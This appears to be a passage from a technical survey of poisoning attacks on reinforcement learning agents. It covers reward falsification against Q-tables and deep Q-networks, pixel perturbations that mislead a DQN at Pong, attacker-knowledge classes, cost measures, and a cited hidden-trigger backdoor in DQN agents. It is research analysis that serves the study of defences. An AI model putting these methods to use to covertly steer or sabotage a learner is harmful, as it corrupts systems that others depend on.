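The optimised attacks come from treating the attacker as a reinforcement learner in its own right. Its state consists of the agent's latest transition together with the whole Q-table, and its action is the number $\delta_t$. Counting the steps of disagreement gives a poor training signal, since the count does not register partial progress, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the amount by which the target actions trail:

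$$\rho=\sum_{s\text{ a target state}}\Big[\max_{a\text{ rejected}}Q_t(s,a)-\max_{a\text{ accepted}}Q_t(s,a)+\eta\Big]_+.$$

They trained the attacker with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that are continuous numbers. To get a non-adaptive attack, they hid the Q-table from the attacker. Training took 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or five million steps before the attacks they report. Only an attacker who can simulate both the agent and its environment could train this way, and with that training included, a 13-step attack seems to take more work than its length suggests.

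TD3 also needed the fast adaptive attack as a starting point. Zhang and colleagues compared three adaptive attacks: TD3 alone, the fast adaptive attack, and a combination in which TD3 learns a correction to the fast adaptive attack's choices. The four tests used chains of 6 and 12 states and a 10-by-10 grid with two different target policies. TD3 alone never achieved all the target actions in any test, only those in states that the agent visited often anyway. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TD3 explores too little. It tries new attacks by adding random noise to its choices, and noise is unlikely to produce the long series of coordinated false rewards needed to lead an agent to a remote state.

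Starting from the fast adaptive attack, TD3 no longer had to discover the routes, only shorten them. The improvement depended on the target policy. In both grid tasks, the target states form a path along which each target action leads to the next target state, so an agent that starts at the beginning of the path learns the target actions in order. The fast adaptive attack always begins with the state farthest from the agent's starting point, which is the top-left corner in these tasks. For one target policy, the path begins at that corner, and TD3 could hardly improve on the attack. For the other, the corner is in the middle of the path, and the combined attack needed about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the fast adaptive attack alone. Starting with the farthest state is therefore safe but not always quickest. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues later proved that finding the quickest teaching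 sequence for a given problem is NP-hard.

The attacker needs only a description of the agent's internal state and a rule for how that state changes, so the method doesn't require the agent to keep a table. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on an agent whose Q-values come from a neural network.

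## How were deep Q-networks first attacked during training?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a Q-learning agent that computes its Q-values with a neural network instead of looking them up in a table. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the first one, which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Each state was a stack of four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. No table could hold every possible state, and an entry for one state would not help with a slightly different one.

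### What the network changes

The network takes the images as input and outputs one Q-value per action. Its output depends on its weights $\theta$, which training adjusts a little at a time so that $Q(s,a;\theta)$ moves towards the learning target

$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-).$$

The target is the same as a tabular agent's, except that it is computed with $\theta^-$, an older copy of the network's weights. The agent refreshes this copy, called the target network, only at intervals. Without it, every update would also shift the target that the network is trained to match. The target network became part of the standard algorithm in 2015.

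The agent also keeps a replay memory of past transitions and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames of a game are too similar to learn from in order. It can therefore train on a falsified transition many times, whereas a tabular Q-learning agent uses each reward once. The 2013 algorithm stores one transition and samples 32 at every step, so it uses each transition 32 times on average before overwriting it.

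Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same settings would work for all the games. An attacker who alters the score before this step can therefore only make the learner receive a reward of −1, 0 or 1, whereas the fast adaptive attack on tabular Q-learning may need much larger changes to the reward.

### Changing the images instead of the rewards

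*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) altered the agent's observations without changing its rewards. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, dates the first reports on the security of deep reinforcement learning to early 2017, when this attack appeared.

The attack uses a known weakness of image classifiers. A change to an image's pixels that is too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel the image, and other networks trained for the same task often mislabel it too. Behzadan and Munir expected Q-networks to share this weakness because they are also functions fitted to images.

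Behzadan and Munir's attacker watches the game and the agent. It can change any pixel by a limited amount before the agent receives the image, but it cannot change the score. It doesn't know the agent's weights or exact architecture, but it knows the reward function and roughly how often the agent refreshes its target network. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an attacker outside a video game might rearrange objects or shine a laser pointer.

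Before the victim starts learning, the attacker trains a DQN of its own on whatever reward function it likes, and the resulting policy becomes the target policy. It also sets up a replica of the victim with random weights, which it trains on the transitions that the victim experiences. Whenever the game produces a new state $s'$, the attacker looks up what the target policy would do there. It then uses the replica to find a small change $\delta$ to the image that gives this action the highest Q-value, and the victim receives $s'+\delta$ in place of $s'$. If the change transfers from the replica to the victim, the victim will probably take the attacker's action. Its learning target also becomes

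$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'+\delta,a';\theta^-),$$

where the attacker's action now attains the maximum.

The equation doesn't guarantee that the victim will learn the attacker's policy, although Behzadan and Munir infer that it will. The target value includes the highest Q-value but not which action attained it. The rewards are also still genuine, so if the victim moves its paddle the wrong way and misses the ball, it loses a point, which is evidence against the attacker's action. In the reward-poisoning attacks, by contrast, the target policy earns the most under the false rewards.

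Altering the images consistently would weaken this attack, although consistency helps an attacker who falsifies rewards. If the attacker altered each image the same way every time it appeared, and no two images became identical, the victim would be playing the same game with slightly different pictures, and in principle it could learn to play just as well. The attacker has to keep recomputing the changes as the victim learns, so it needs an up-to-date replica of the victim.

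### The Pong experiment

Behzadan and Munir tested the attack on a version of Pong with a modest computer opponent. The agent received four 80-by-80 greyscale frames and could move its paddle up, move it down or leave it still. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the discount factor was 0.99. Without the attack, the agent needed about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51% of games. After two weeks, it won more than 80%.

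They first checked whether small changes to the images could alter which action the network selected. At regular intervals during training, they took 100 random observations from the replay memory and used two standard methods to try to make the network select a randomly chosen wrong action. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which picks out the pixels with the most influence on the output, succeeded every time. The success rate of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts all the pixels slightly in one step, fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 training observations.

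Next they trained a second network of similar architecture on the same replay memory. More than 70% of the changes computed for the first network also affected the second. These conditions favoured transfer, since an attacker who doesn't know the architecture may build a replica that differs more. Affecting the second network is also not enough for the attack to succeed, because with three actions to choose from, the misled network can still pick one the attacker didn't want.

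In the full attack, the attacker's reward was the negative of the game score, so its policy was to lose. The attacker used JSMA on the replica to alter the images at every observation. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent and stayed there for the rest of the experiment. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017), a second account of the same experiment, reports that the two reward curves separated at 12 epochs.

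### Did the victim learn the attacker's policy?

The title of Behzadan and Munir's paper describes "policy induction," but their experiment shows just that the attack made the agent lose at Pong. They reported only the game reward and never measured how often the victim's choices matched the target policy. Losing doesn't show that the attacker controlled the agent, because an agent that has learned nothing also loses. An attack that merely stopped the victim from learning could have produced the same reward curve.

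The reward curve also doesn't show whether the attack damaged the policy or only caused mistakes while it was running, because Behzadan and Munir measured the reward while the attacker was still altering the images. The victim might have played well on clean images. This may be why Zhang and colleagues list the paper among test-time attacks, although Behzadan and Munir present it as an attack on training.

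A follow-up, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017), helps with the second problem. This time the attacker knew the victim's weights and wanted any wrong action rather than a particular one. The attack began when the agents had nearly finished learning Pong or Breakout, and altered each image with a fixed probability. At probabilities of 80% and 100%, the agents did not recover during the experiment and afterwards played badly even on clean images, so altered images can damage the policy itself. At 20% and 40%, performance fell temporarily, and the agents then played clean games almost as well as before. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery starts once the replay memory holds enough altered images for the agent to learn from them. That fits the point about genuine rewards, since the agent can still learn from them which actions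 work.

*Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) tested the replica-based attack on three other Atari games. The ordinary DQN performed worse in all three, so the disruption was not limited to Pong, but the paper again measured only performance.

Some evidence suggests that redirecting a deep learner is harder than disrupting it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) attacked agents learning to protect a simulated network of 32 computers. The attacker falsified the agent's information about which computers an intruder had taken over. Preventing the agent from taking a particular action was more effective than tricking it into taking one. Later studies of attacks on deep learners measured control over actions directly. For example, *Beware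 Untrusted Simulators* (2026) reports success rates above 90% for a hidden trigger planted in DQN agents on two Atari games, also without changing the rewards.

### Falsifying a deep Q-network's rewards

Han and colleagues first attacked the rewards used to train a double DQN, a variant that uses one network to choose the best next action and another to evaluate it. The attacker flipped the sign of the rewards in the training batches that would most increase the network's training error when flipped. This raised the error and delayed learning, but the agent still learned the best actions.

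Part of the reason may be that a larger error doesn't necessarily change which action ranks first. If an attacker flipped the signs of 5% of rewards at random, the average reward for every action would shrink to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times its true value, and the optimal policy would stay the same. Han and colleagues chose their flips more carefully, but still to increase the error rather than to change the ranking.

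Zhang and colleagues targeted the agent's performance instead. In an appendix to their work on Q-tables, they attacked a DQN on Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1 until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The attack began after the agent had learned to balance the pole for all 200 steps, and the agent continued to train during the attack.

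As before, they trained the attacker with the TD3 algorithm. To know the agent's full internal state, the attacker would need all the network's weights and the contents of the replay memory. To reduce the amount of information, they froze every layer except the last. The attacker's goal was to make the agent perform as badly as possible.

They compared the trained attacker with one that simply subtracted 1.1 from every reward. In Cartpole, this changes the reward for each step from 1 to -0.1, so the agent does best to drop the pole quickly. The simple attack is therefore a sensible one in Cartpole, though it would not change the optimal policy in a task that never ends. The trained attacker still ruined the agent's performance much faster. This shows that an adaptive reward attack can work on a network, at least on a small task with most of the network frozen. The experiment had no target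 policy, so it did not test whether such an attack can make the agent learn a chosen one.

### Why proofs about tables do not cover networks

An update to a Q-table changes one entry. An update to a network changes weights that all the Q-values share. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, worked out the effect. If the agent trains on action $a$ in state $s$ with learning rate $\alpha$, the value of any other pair $(\bar s,\bar a)$ changes by approximately

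$$\alpha\,k\,\big[y-Q(s,a;\theta)\big],\qquad k=\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a;\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta).$$

The number $k$ measures how much the two Q-values depend on the same weights. When Q-values are stored in a table, $k$ is zero for any two different entries.

In the example with states A and B, staying in A is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. If these values are stored in a table, an attacker who wants the agent to move has to lower the value of staying by just over 1. Suppose instead that a network computes the values, and any change to the value of staying in A changes the value of moving by half as much in the same direction. Lowering staying by 1.1, to 8.9, also lowers moving to 8.45, so the agent still stays. The attacker has to lower staying by more than 2, and the values in B may change as well.

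Because of this coupling, Zhang and colleagues' proof of safety thresholds does not apply to networks. Their comparison with imaginary agents works because a higher reward never lowers any entry in a table. In a network, $k$ can be negative, so a higher reward in one state can lower a value in another. The proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which is impractical when the states are images. A false reward too small to change a tabular agent's final policy might therefore still change a network's.

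The guarantees for attackers fail too. Ma and colleagues could choose any Q-table and compute rewards that produce it, but a network may be unable to represent the values the attacker wants. Even if it can, training on consistent false rewards may not converge to those values, because a network's updates can increase the distance between two Q-functions, which the Bellman update shrinks in a table. Achiam and colleagues proved convergence for the simpler case where Q-values are linear in fixed features, provided the features overlap very little. For each state-action pair, the combined influence of all the others, weighted by how often they occur in the replay memory, must be at most $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ of the pair's influence on itself. With $\gamma=0.99$ that is 1/199. They call the condition extremely restrictive, and standard deep Q-learning had no known convergence guarantee at the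 time.

The side effects of an update are large. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found that a single update to a DQN playing Atari games changes the preferred action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. In Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed with each update after the agent's score had stopped improving. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how these unintended changes in values and policy reinforce each other. Schaul and colleagues also found that the changes drop sharply when only a linear layer is trained, so the partly frozen network in the Cartpole experiment was probably steadier than an ordinary DQN.

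In the tabular setting, an attack succeeds if the agent adopts a target policy and keeps it. This definition is unsuitable for networks because their preferred actions change constantly. A DQN that changes 5% of its preferred actions at every update would be unlikely to meet the definition over many states, even for a policy it had learned from genuine rewards.

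## What did the attackers have to know, and how was success measured?

The early attacks rely on different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and different measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. Huang and Zhu proposed a four-class scale to describe an attacker's knowledge.

### Four classes of attacker

An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities, the true cost of every action in every state, and everything the agent has done so far. A peer attacker knows only the states the agent visited, the actions it took and the costs it incurred. An ignorant attacker sees only the costs, and a blind attacker sees nothing.

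In the example with states A and B, where staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, an omniscient attacker can calculate the smallest reward changes that would mislead the agent before the agent takes a step. A peer attacker has to wait until the agent has tried both actions in both states. An ignorant attacker who turns every 1 into 0 and every 0 into 1 makes the agent always move. But that rule can't make the agent move in A and stay in B, because the rewards are the same in both states.

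An attacker's knowledge and power are separate matters. If an attacker who cannot see the rewards adds the same number to all of them, the best action does not change, but reversing the sign of every reward would make the agent always move. Huang and Zhu note that an omniscient attacker need not be omnipotent. It may, for example, be able to change only the sign of a cost, or only the costs in some states.

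Huang and Zhu's method for calculating false costs requires an omniscient attacker. Their scale of attacker knowledge leaves out the learning algorithm and the agent's internal state, which matter a great deal in some other attacks.

### The early attacks side by side

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that maximise average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The attacker knows the environment but not which algorithm the agent runs. The table compares this attack with four others.

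| Attack | Class | Environment | Algorithm | Learner's internal state | What changes | Limit on the change | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Peer | Only the stored dataset | Known | Not needed | Stored rewards | None, but the attacker minimises the total | All data at once |
| Huang and Zhu | Omniscient | Known | Known | Not needed | Costs | None, but the attacker minimises the total | Step by step, by a fixed rule |
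| Zhang and colleagues | Omniscient | Known | Known, with all settings | Q-table known at every step | Rewards | Cap on each change | Step by step |
| Behzadan and Munir | Peer | Reward function and observed transitions | Known roughly | Estimated with a replica | Observed images | Cap on each change | Step by step |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | Omniscient | Known | Only that regret is low | Not needed | Rewards or transitions | None, but the attacker minimises the total | Either |

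Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, criticise earlier work, including the batch attack, for assuming that the attacker knows the environment. This is unfair to Ma and colleagues, whose attacker needs only the training data. The learner plans with estimates from the same data, so the attack works even if those estimates are wrong. Ma and colleagues do make a different strong assumption, that the attacker knows which model the learner will pick if several fit the data equally well.

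Assuming that the attacker can see the Q-table is less demanding than it sounds, because each Q-learning update is a fixed calculation from the old table, the latest transition and the reward. An attacker who knows the initial table and the learning rates, and who sees every step, can therefore keep an exact copy without access to the agent's memory. This doesn't work for a deep Q-network, whose initial weights and training samples are random, so Behzadan and Munir had to use an approximate replica. They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's reward function could infer one from the victim's behaviour.

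The usual labels hide some of these differences. Sun and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it knows the learner's parameters, even if it knows nothing about the environment in advance. Demontis and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it knows everything about the system, black-box if it knows nothing, and gray-box otherwise. Behzadan and Munir's attack is black-box by Sun and colleagues' definition and gray-box by Demontis and colleagues'.

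Demontis and colleagues consider white-box attacks often unrealistic but useful for testing the worst case. The strong assumptions make the safety results more general, because a reward change that is too small for an attacker who sees everything to impose a policy is also too small for one who sees less. The successful attacks don't necessarily carry over, since a weaker attacker may lack the information they use.

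### A contributor, a user and a sensor

A contributor to a shared dataset can write their own records before training starts, as the batch attack requires. They can read other people's records if the dataset is public, but they can't edit them. The tabular learner averages the rewards for each state and action, so a contributor who owns a tenth of the records behind an average has to change each of their rewards ten times as much as an intruder who can edit every record. In the two-state example, this contributor would have to set each of their rewards for staying to −9 to lower the average from 1 to 0.

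Many systems would reject such a number. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this contributor can lower the average reward for staying only to 0.9 and raise the average for moving only to 0.1, so the agent still stays. The contributor would have to own more than half of the records to make the agent always move by changing rewards alone. They would also have to guess the learning algorithm, because whoever downloads the data may choose it later.

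A user who gives feedback can at best act as a peer attacker on a small part of the agent's experience, and can't keep an accurate copy of the Q-table, because other users' feedback also changes it. Sun and colleagues describe a recommender system in which the state is the user, the action is the recommended item and the reward is a click. An attacker might fake a click, overstate a teenager's age or insert an item into the list of recommendations. An ordinary user could click dishonestly or lie about their age, but would need access to the system to insert a recommendation. The user also can't choose the size of the false reward, since a click counts the same whoever makes it.

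Manipulating transitions may be more natural than manipulating rewards when users can influence the next state. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a conversational agent whose state is the history of the conversation, so the user's next message becomes part of the next state.

An attacker who controls a sensor comes closest to meeting the assumptions of the online attacks. Someone who spoofs a drone's GPS signal, an example from Huang and Zhu, can falsify a distance-based reward at every step. They may also know roughly how the drone moves, but not how its designers weighted distance against other goals.

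In the Pong experiment, the agent read the screen eight times a second, so this attacker had at most 125 milliseconds to compute each change. Behzadan and Munir assume that the attacker can work faster than the agent reads, delay the reading, or predict the next state. Demontis and colleagues point out that some attackers learn what happened only seconds later, when the system's state has already changed.

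### Cheap by one measure, expensive by another

Suppose a file contains 100 rewards. One attacker changes a single reward by 10, and another changes every reward by 0.5.

| Measure | One change of 10 | 100 changes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed rewards | 1 | 100 |
| Sum of absolute changes (1-norm) | 10 | 50 |
| Root of the sum of squares (2-norm) | 10 | 5 |
| Largest change | 10 | 0.5 |

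Spreading the changes out makes the attack five times as large when measured by the 1-norm, half as large by the 2-norm, and one-twentieth as large by the largest single change.

The same reversal occurs in the first maze of Ma and colleagues. Their sparse attack raises one reward by 3.27, so its size is 3.27 by all three norms. Their dense attack changes 16 rewards. It is smaller by the 2-norm (2.64) and by the largest change (2.14), but its absolute changes add up to at least 6.9, more than twice the sparse attack's total.

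The sensible way to measure the size of an attack depends on the obstacle the attacker faces. The largest change matters most if a program rejects rewards outside a certain range, while the number of changes matters most if the attacker has to alter records one at a time. Huang and Zhu note that minimising the number of changes is a combinatorial problem, whereas minimising their 2-norm is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

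Online attackers have a further problem, because they pay again whenever the agent repeats an action whose reward they falsify. Huang and Zhu suggest discounting later changes. With a discount factor of 0.9, changing every reward by 0.5 then costs 5 in total, however long the attack lasts. Rakhsha and colleagues instead define an average cost over $T$ steps,

$$\frac1T\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}|\delta_t|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

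where $\delta_t$ is the change to the reward at step $t$. They consider the largest change the best measure for an agent that plans offline, and the 1-norm the most relevant for one that learns online.

The choice of $p$ strongly affects the measured cost. An attacker who changes every reward by 0.5 for 10,000 steps has an average cost of 0.5 if $p=1$, but only 0.005 if $p=2$. If the attack continues, the second figure keeps falling towards zero, even though the attacker is still changing every reward by the same amount. A fall towards zero shows that the changes themselves are dying out only if $p=1$. Rakhsha and colleagues used $p=1$ in their online experiments, where the total cost of attacks that had a lower cost offline grew in proportion to time.

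Sun and colleagues set separate limits on the number of training iterations the attacker may poison (the "budget") and the amount of change allowed in any one iteration (the "power"). In these terms, Zhang and colleagues limit the attacker's power but not its budget.

### When has an attack worked?

On the row of five states with a goal at the right end, the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall when it is in the leftmost state and to walk right everywhere else. Suppose an unattacked agent has learned to walk right everywhere, starts each episode next to the goal, and explores with probability 0.1.

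Zhang and colleagues count the steps on which the Q-table disagrees with the target policy in at least one state. By that measure, the agent in this example disagrees with the target 100% of the time before the attack begins. In some experiments they also report how many of the target actions the agent has adopted, which here is three out of four, or 75%. Rakhsha and colleagues use the average mismatch, the share of steps on which the agent's actual action differs from the target. Because the agent hardly ever visits the leftmost state, its mismatch is only about 5% even without an attack, nearly all of it from random moves. An attack that had changed nothing would therefore appear 95% successful.

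To measure success, an attacker who wants to plant a fault in a rarely visited state needs to look at the Q-table. The average mismatch is enough for one who wants to steer everyday behaviour, though it can't fall to zero if the agent explores at a fixed rate, however well the agent has learned the target policy.

The Pong experiment measured the loss of true reward, which reflects harm more than control. In the two-state example, an attacker who makes the agent move in A and stay in B has complete control of the policy, but the agent loses only 1 of its total reward of 10 if it starts in A, and nothing if it starts in B. If the attacker makes the agent always move, the agent loses all 10.

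Sun and colleagues argue that causing as much harm as possible is usually the harder goal for an attacker who doesn't know the environment. The attacker first has to find the worst policy, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. An action with a low immediate reward may lead to a state with a very high one, in which case luring the agent into taking that action would help it.

### Costs as a share of the original rewards

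Ma and colleagues report the cost of each attack alongside the norm of the original rewards. The table gives each cost as a percentage of that norm. For the middle column, the norm is calculated after subtracting the mean from the original rewards, as a NeurIPS reviewer suggested.

| Problem | Share, 2-norm | Share after subtracting the mean | Share, 1-norm (sparse attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 141% | 200% | 200% |
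| First maze | 12.2% | 14.6% | 3.1% |
| Second maze | 3.4% | about 9% | 0.9% |
| Vehicle | 0.65% | 1.7% | 0.26% |

The corrected figures can be calculated from the published norms. In the vehicle data, for example, no reward is positive and the 400 absolute values add up to 2,088.57, so the mean is −5.22. Subtracting the mean reduces the norm from 112.94 to about 43. Much of the original norm therefore came from the mean, which has no effect on the policy. In the first maze, the norms imply that only four of the 72 stored rewards are −10, and those four account for 86% of the sum of squares.

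Changing the units can also alter the percentages. Suppose someone converts the rewards in the two-state example from dollars to cents. Staying now earns 100, so the smallest attack has to reverse a difference of 100 instead of 1. If the attacker still requires a margin of 1, the attack has size 101 and the norm of the original rewards is 141.4. The ratio falls from 141% to 71% because the margin did not grow with the rewards.

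Units also affect Huang and Zhu's general objective, in which the attacker gains 1 for success and subtracts the cost of the attack. In the two-state example, the lowest possible cost is slightly more than 1, so the attacker would leave the agent alone. If the same rewards were expressed in thousands of dollars, the cost would be about 0.001 and the attack would be well worth making.

Subtracting the mean doesn't solve the problem, because reward shaping can also change the spread of the rewards. If state A has a potential of 100 and state B has a potential of 0, the rewards for staying and moving become −9 and −100 in A, and 1 and 90 in B. The agent's choices, the margins between them, and the smallest successful attack all stay the same. But the attack's size of 2 is now only 1.5% of the norm of the unpoisoned rewards, whether or not the mean is subtracted.

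A fairer yardstick is the gap $g$ between the Q-values of the best action and the target action in the state where the target does worst. This gap grows in proportion to the rewards and isn't affected by shaping. If the attacker measures an attack by its largest single change and needs almost no margin, the smallest successful attack is half of $g$ for "always move" in the two-state example, half of $g$ for keeping the valve shut at the reservoir's highest level (17.66 out of 35.32), and about three quarters of $g$ on the five-state chain (0.103 out of 0.139). Relative to $g$, the attacks are much more alike than the percentages in the table suggest, and none of them is small.

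### What the experiments left out

The early papers often describe their attacks as stealthy or hard to detect, but they do not test them against a detector. Rakhsha and colleagues treat a stealthy attack as one with minimal cost, while Ma and colleagues suggest that changing fewer records makes an attack harder to detect. But when an attack changes fewer records, each change usually has to be larger, which is why the sparse attack on the vehicle would be easy to spot. A proper test would report how often a particular detector catches the attack and how often it flags clean data.

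The experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when the attacker is wrong about the learner. Ma and colleagues tested each set of false rewards on the algorithm they had computed it for. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attacker for their deep Q-network. Behzadan and Munir tried their altered images on a second network, but they examined only its immediate output, not the policy it would later learn.

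Most of the test problems were tiny. The reservoir has three states, Rakhsha and colleagues' main example has four, and the mazes of Ma and colleagues have 18 and 31 cells. The largest problem in which Zhang and colleagues attacked a Q-table was a 100-cell grid. Rakhsha and colleagues timed their calculations on a 100-state chain. Computing false rewards took 0.8 seconds, while computing false transitions took 157 seconds, up from 3.3 seconds with four states.

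Backgammon, by comparison, has about $10^{20}$ states, and Demontis and colleagues note that autonomous driving usually has infinitely many. Their survey lists six attacks that researchers had evaluated on driving tasks, including the one on the simulated vehicle. No one had tried any of them on a real car, partly, according to Demontis and colleagues, because an autonomous vehicle usually costs more than $20,000.

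## How far does an attack designed for one algorithm reach?

The early papers computed each attack for one algorithm and tested it on that algorithm. Whether the same false rewards would mislead a different learner depends on which details of the original algorithm the attacker used to compute them.

### What each attack takes from its victim

The batch attack of Ma and colleagues relies on the learner averaging the recorded rewards. Suppose a file holds 11 records of an action, each with a reward of 1, and the attacker needs the learner to estimate 0. It can lower all 11 rewards by 1, or a single reward by 11. Both bring the average to 0, and the absolute changes sum to 11 either way. A learner that takes the median would estimate 0 after the equal shift but still 1 after the single large change. An equal shift never requires a larger total change, so the attacker can use it to protect against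 this difference.

The attack on the linear controller uses the victim's formula for the optimal controller and its least-squares fit to the rewards. In the dense version, all the false rewards lie on one quadratic function. Any learner that fits this function and optimises it with the same dynamics and discount factor arrives at the target controller, whether or not it solves a Riccati equation. The sparse version is more fragile because it changes only 10 of 400 rewards and relies on the large influence that least squares gives such outliers. A learner that minimised the sum of absolute errors would almost certainly ignore them, because the original quadratic passes exactly through the other 390.

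The fast adaptive attack on Q-learning depends most on its victim, because it calculates each false reward from the current Q-table and the learning rate. In the example with states A and B, a reward change of 1.22 lowers the value of staying from 10 to 8.9 if the learning rate is 0.9. If the rate is actually 0.1, the same change lowers the value only to 9.88, and the agent keeps choosing to stay. An attacker who tracks the Q-table with a copy that assumes a rate of 0.9 would record 8.9 and move on to the next step of the attack.

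An attacker needs much less information to design Huang and Zhu's false costs, which depend on the environment and the discount factor but not on the learning rate or the Q-table.

### Why one poisoned problem can catch many learners

In a training-time attack, the attacker can present a false MDP in which the target policy is the only optimal one. Any learner that eventually finds the optimal policy of the problem it faces will then find the target, so the attacker doesn't have to steer its calculations. The tutorial from MPI-SWS calls this open-loop control. It lists as an advantage that the method works on any reinforcement learner, and as a drawback that it may be slow.

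Tabular Q-learning on the poisoned batch is a simple test of the argument. Suppose the learner repeatedly draws random records from the batch and updates its table with a shrinking learning rate. Over the draws of action $a$ in state $s$, the reward averages $\hat R(s,a)$ and the next state follows $\hat P(\cdot|s,a)$, the same estimates that the model-based learner computes. The learner is therefore doing Q-learning in the estimated MDP, and it converges to the same Q-table as the model-based learner. In the two-state example, it ends with 9 for staying and 10 for moving, so the attack works on an algorithm that Ma and colleagues never considered.

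The size of the target action's lead in Q-value limits how long the learner can take to rank that action first. In the first maze, the sparse attack raises the largest Q-value to 32.7 and leaves the target action ahead by at least 0.1 in every cell. If the learner starts from zeros, goes through the 72 records in order and uses a learning rate of 0.5, each pass shrinks the largest error by at least 5%. After 127 passes the error is below 0.05, half the smallest lead, so the target action must rank first in every cell.

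### A learner with another discount factor

The argument assumes that attacker and learner agree on what "optimal" means, and the discount factor is part of that definition. The sparse attack on the first maze shows how much can depend on it. An agent on the short cut reaches the goal eight moves sooner, so it collects the bonus of 3.27 there eight more times. With discount factor $\gamma$, those eight payments are worth

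$$3.27\,\big(\gamma^4+\gamma^5+\dots+\gamma^{11}\big),$$

and they have to outweigh the two rewards of −10 on the short cut. Ma and colleagues computed the bonus for $\gamma=0.9$. The table gives the value of each route to learners with other discount factors.

| Discount factor | Short cut | Detour | Lead of the short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −10.92 | −3.28 | −7.64 |
| 0.899 | 2.80 | 2.81 | −0.01 |
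| 0.9 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 295.2 | 281.2 | 14.0 |

The attack fails if the learner's discount factor is lower by 0.001. The optimiser makes the bonus only as large as the margin requires, so a learner that discounts future rewards slightly more will take the detour. At a discount factor of 0.8, the bonus would have to be about 7.8 for the attack to work.

A more patient learner takes the short cut, but it doesn't adopt the whole target policy. In the first cell of the detour, the target policy is to keep going, which is worth 285.0 with $\gamma=0.99$, while turning back and taking the short cut is worth 291.2. A learner that maximises its average reward per step, with no discounting, has no reason to prefer either route, because both lead to the goal and have a long-run average of 3.27.

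Some attacks don't have this weakness. In the two-state example, always moving earns more than staying once, by the difference between the two false rewards, whatever the discount factor. More generally, if every target action gives the same reward and every other action gives less, the target policy is best at each step for any discount factor. This protection can require much larger changes to the rewards. In the maze, the target actions on the short cut and at the goal have rewards of −10, −10, −1, 2 and 0. Making these five rewards equal takes a total change of at least 22, nearly seven times the total change in the sparse attack.

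### Learners that never reach the optimum

A learner may also share the attacker's objective and still miss the optimum of the poisoned problem. Suppose the learner in the two-state example assumes that $Q(s,a)=u(s)+v(a)$, one number for the state plus one for the action, instead of keeping a table. It then ranks the actions the same way in both states. It can learn to move in both, but it can't represent the policy of moving in A and staying in B, even if the attacker makes that policy uniquely optimal.

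Other learners penalize actions that appear rarely in the data. Suppose the file contains 100 records of staying and one of moving for each state, as a log from a well-behaved agent might. With a margin of 1, the smallest attack by the Euclidean norm lowers the rewards for staying from 1 to 0.98 and raises the single reward for moving from 0 to 1.98. A learner that subtracts $2/\sqrt n$ from an average based on $n$ records would value staying at 0.78 and moving at −0.02, so it would still stay. The attack mostly changes the rare records because shifting an average based on few records takes a smaller total change, but the learner penalizes those averages the most. An attacker who knew about the penalty could allow for it with a larger margin.

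Learning can also stop too early for an attack to work. Value iteration that starts from zeros and runs for $k$ passes finds the policy that is best over $k$ steps. In the maze with the sparse attack, the short cut is behind by 0.30 after 11 passes and ahead by 0.10 after 12. Stopping after 11 passes is hardly a defence, though, because an unattacked learner wouldn't have found the way to the goal by then either. The two-state attack works from the first pass because the false reward for moving exceeds the one for staying. The delay can be much longer for online learners, as with the non-adaptive attack on the five-state chain, which took 9,430 steps.

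### Attacking a learner whose algorithm is unknown

Rakhsha and colleagues turned the general argument into an attack with guarantees. Their attacker knows the environment and that the learner maximises $\rho$, its long-run average reward per step, but does not know which algorithm the learner runs. Average reward suits tasks that never end, such as managing an inventory.

They assume that every policy keeps visiting every state. A policy $\pi$ then has a fixed long-run share of time $\mu^\pi(s)$ in each state, and

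$$\rho^\pi=\sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\,R(s,\pi(s)).$$

The two-state example breaks this assumption, since an agent that always stays never sees the other state. The example would meet it if the next state were chosen at random in 10% of steps, so that each action had its intended effect 95% of the time.

| Policy | Time in A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 50% | 1 |
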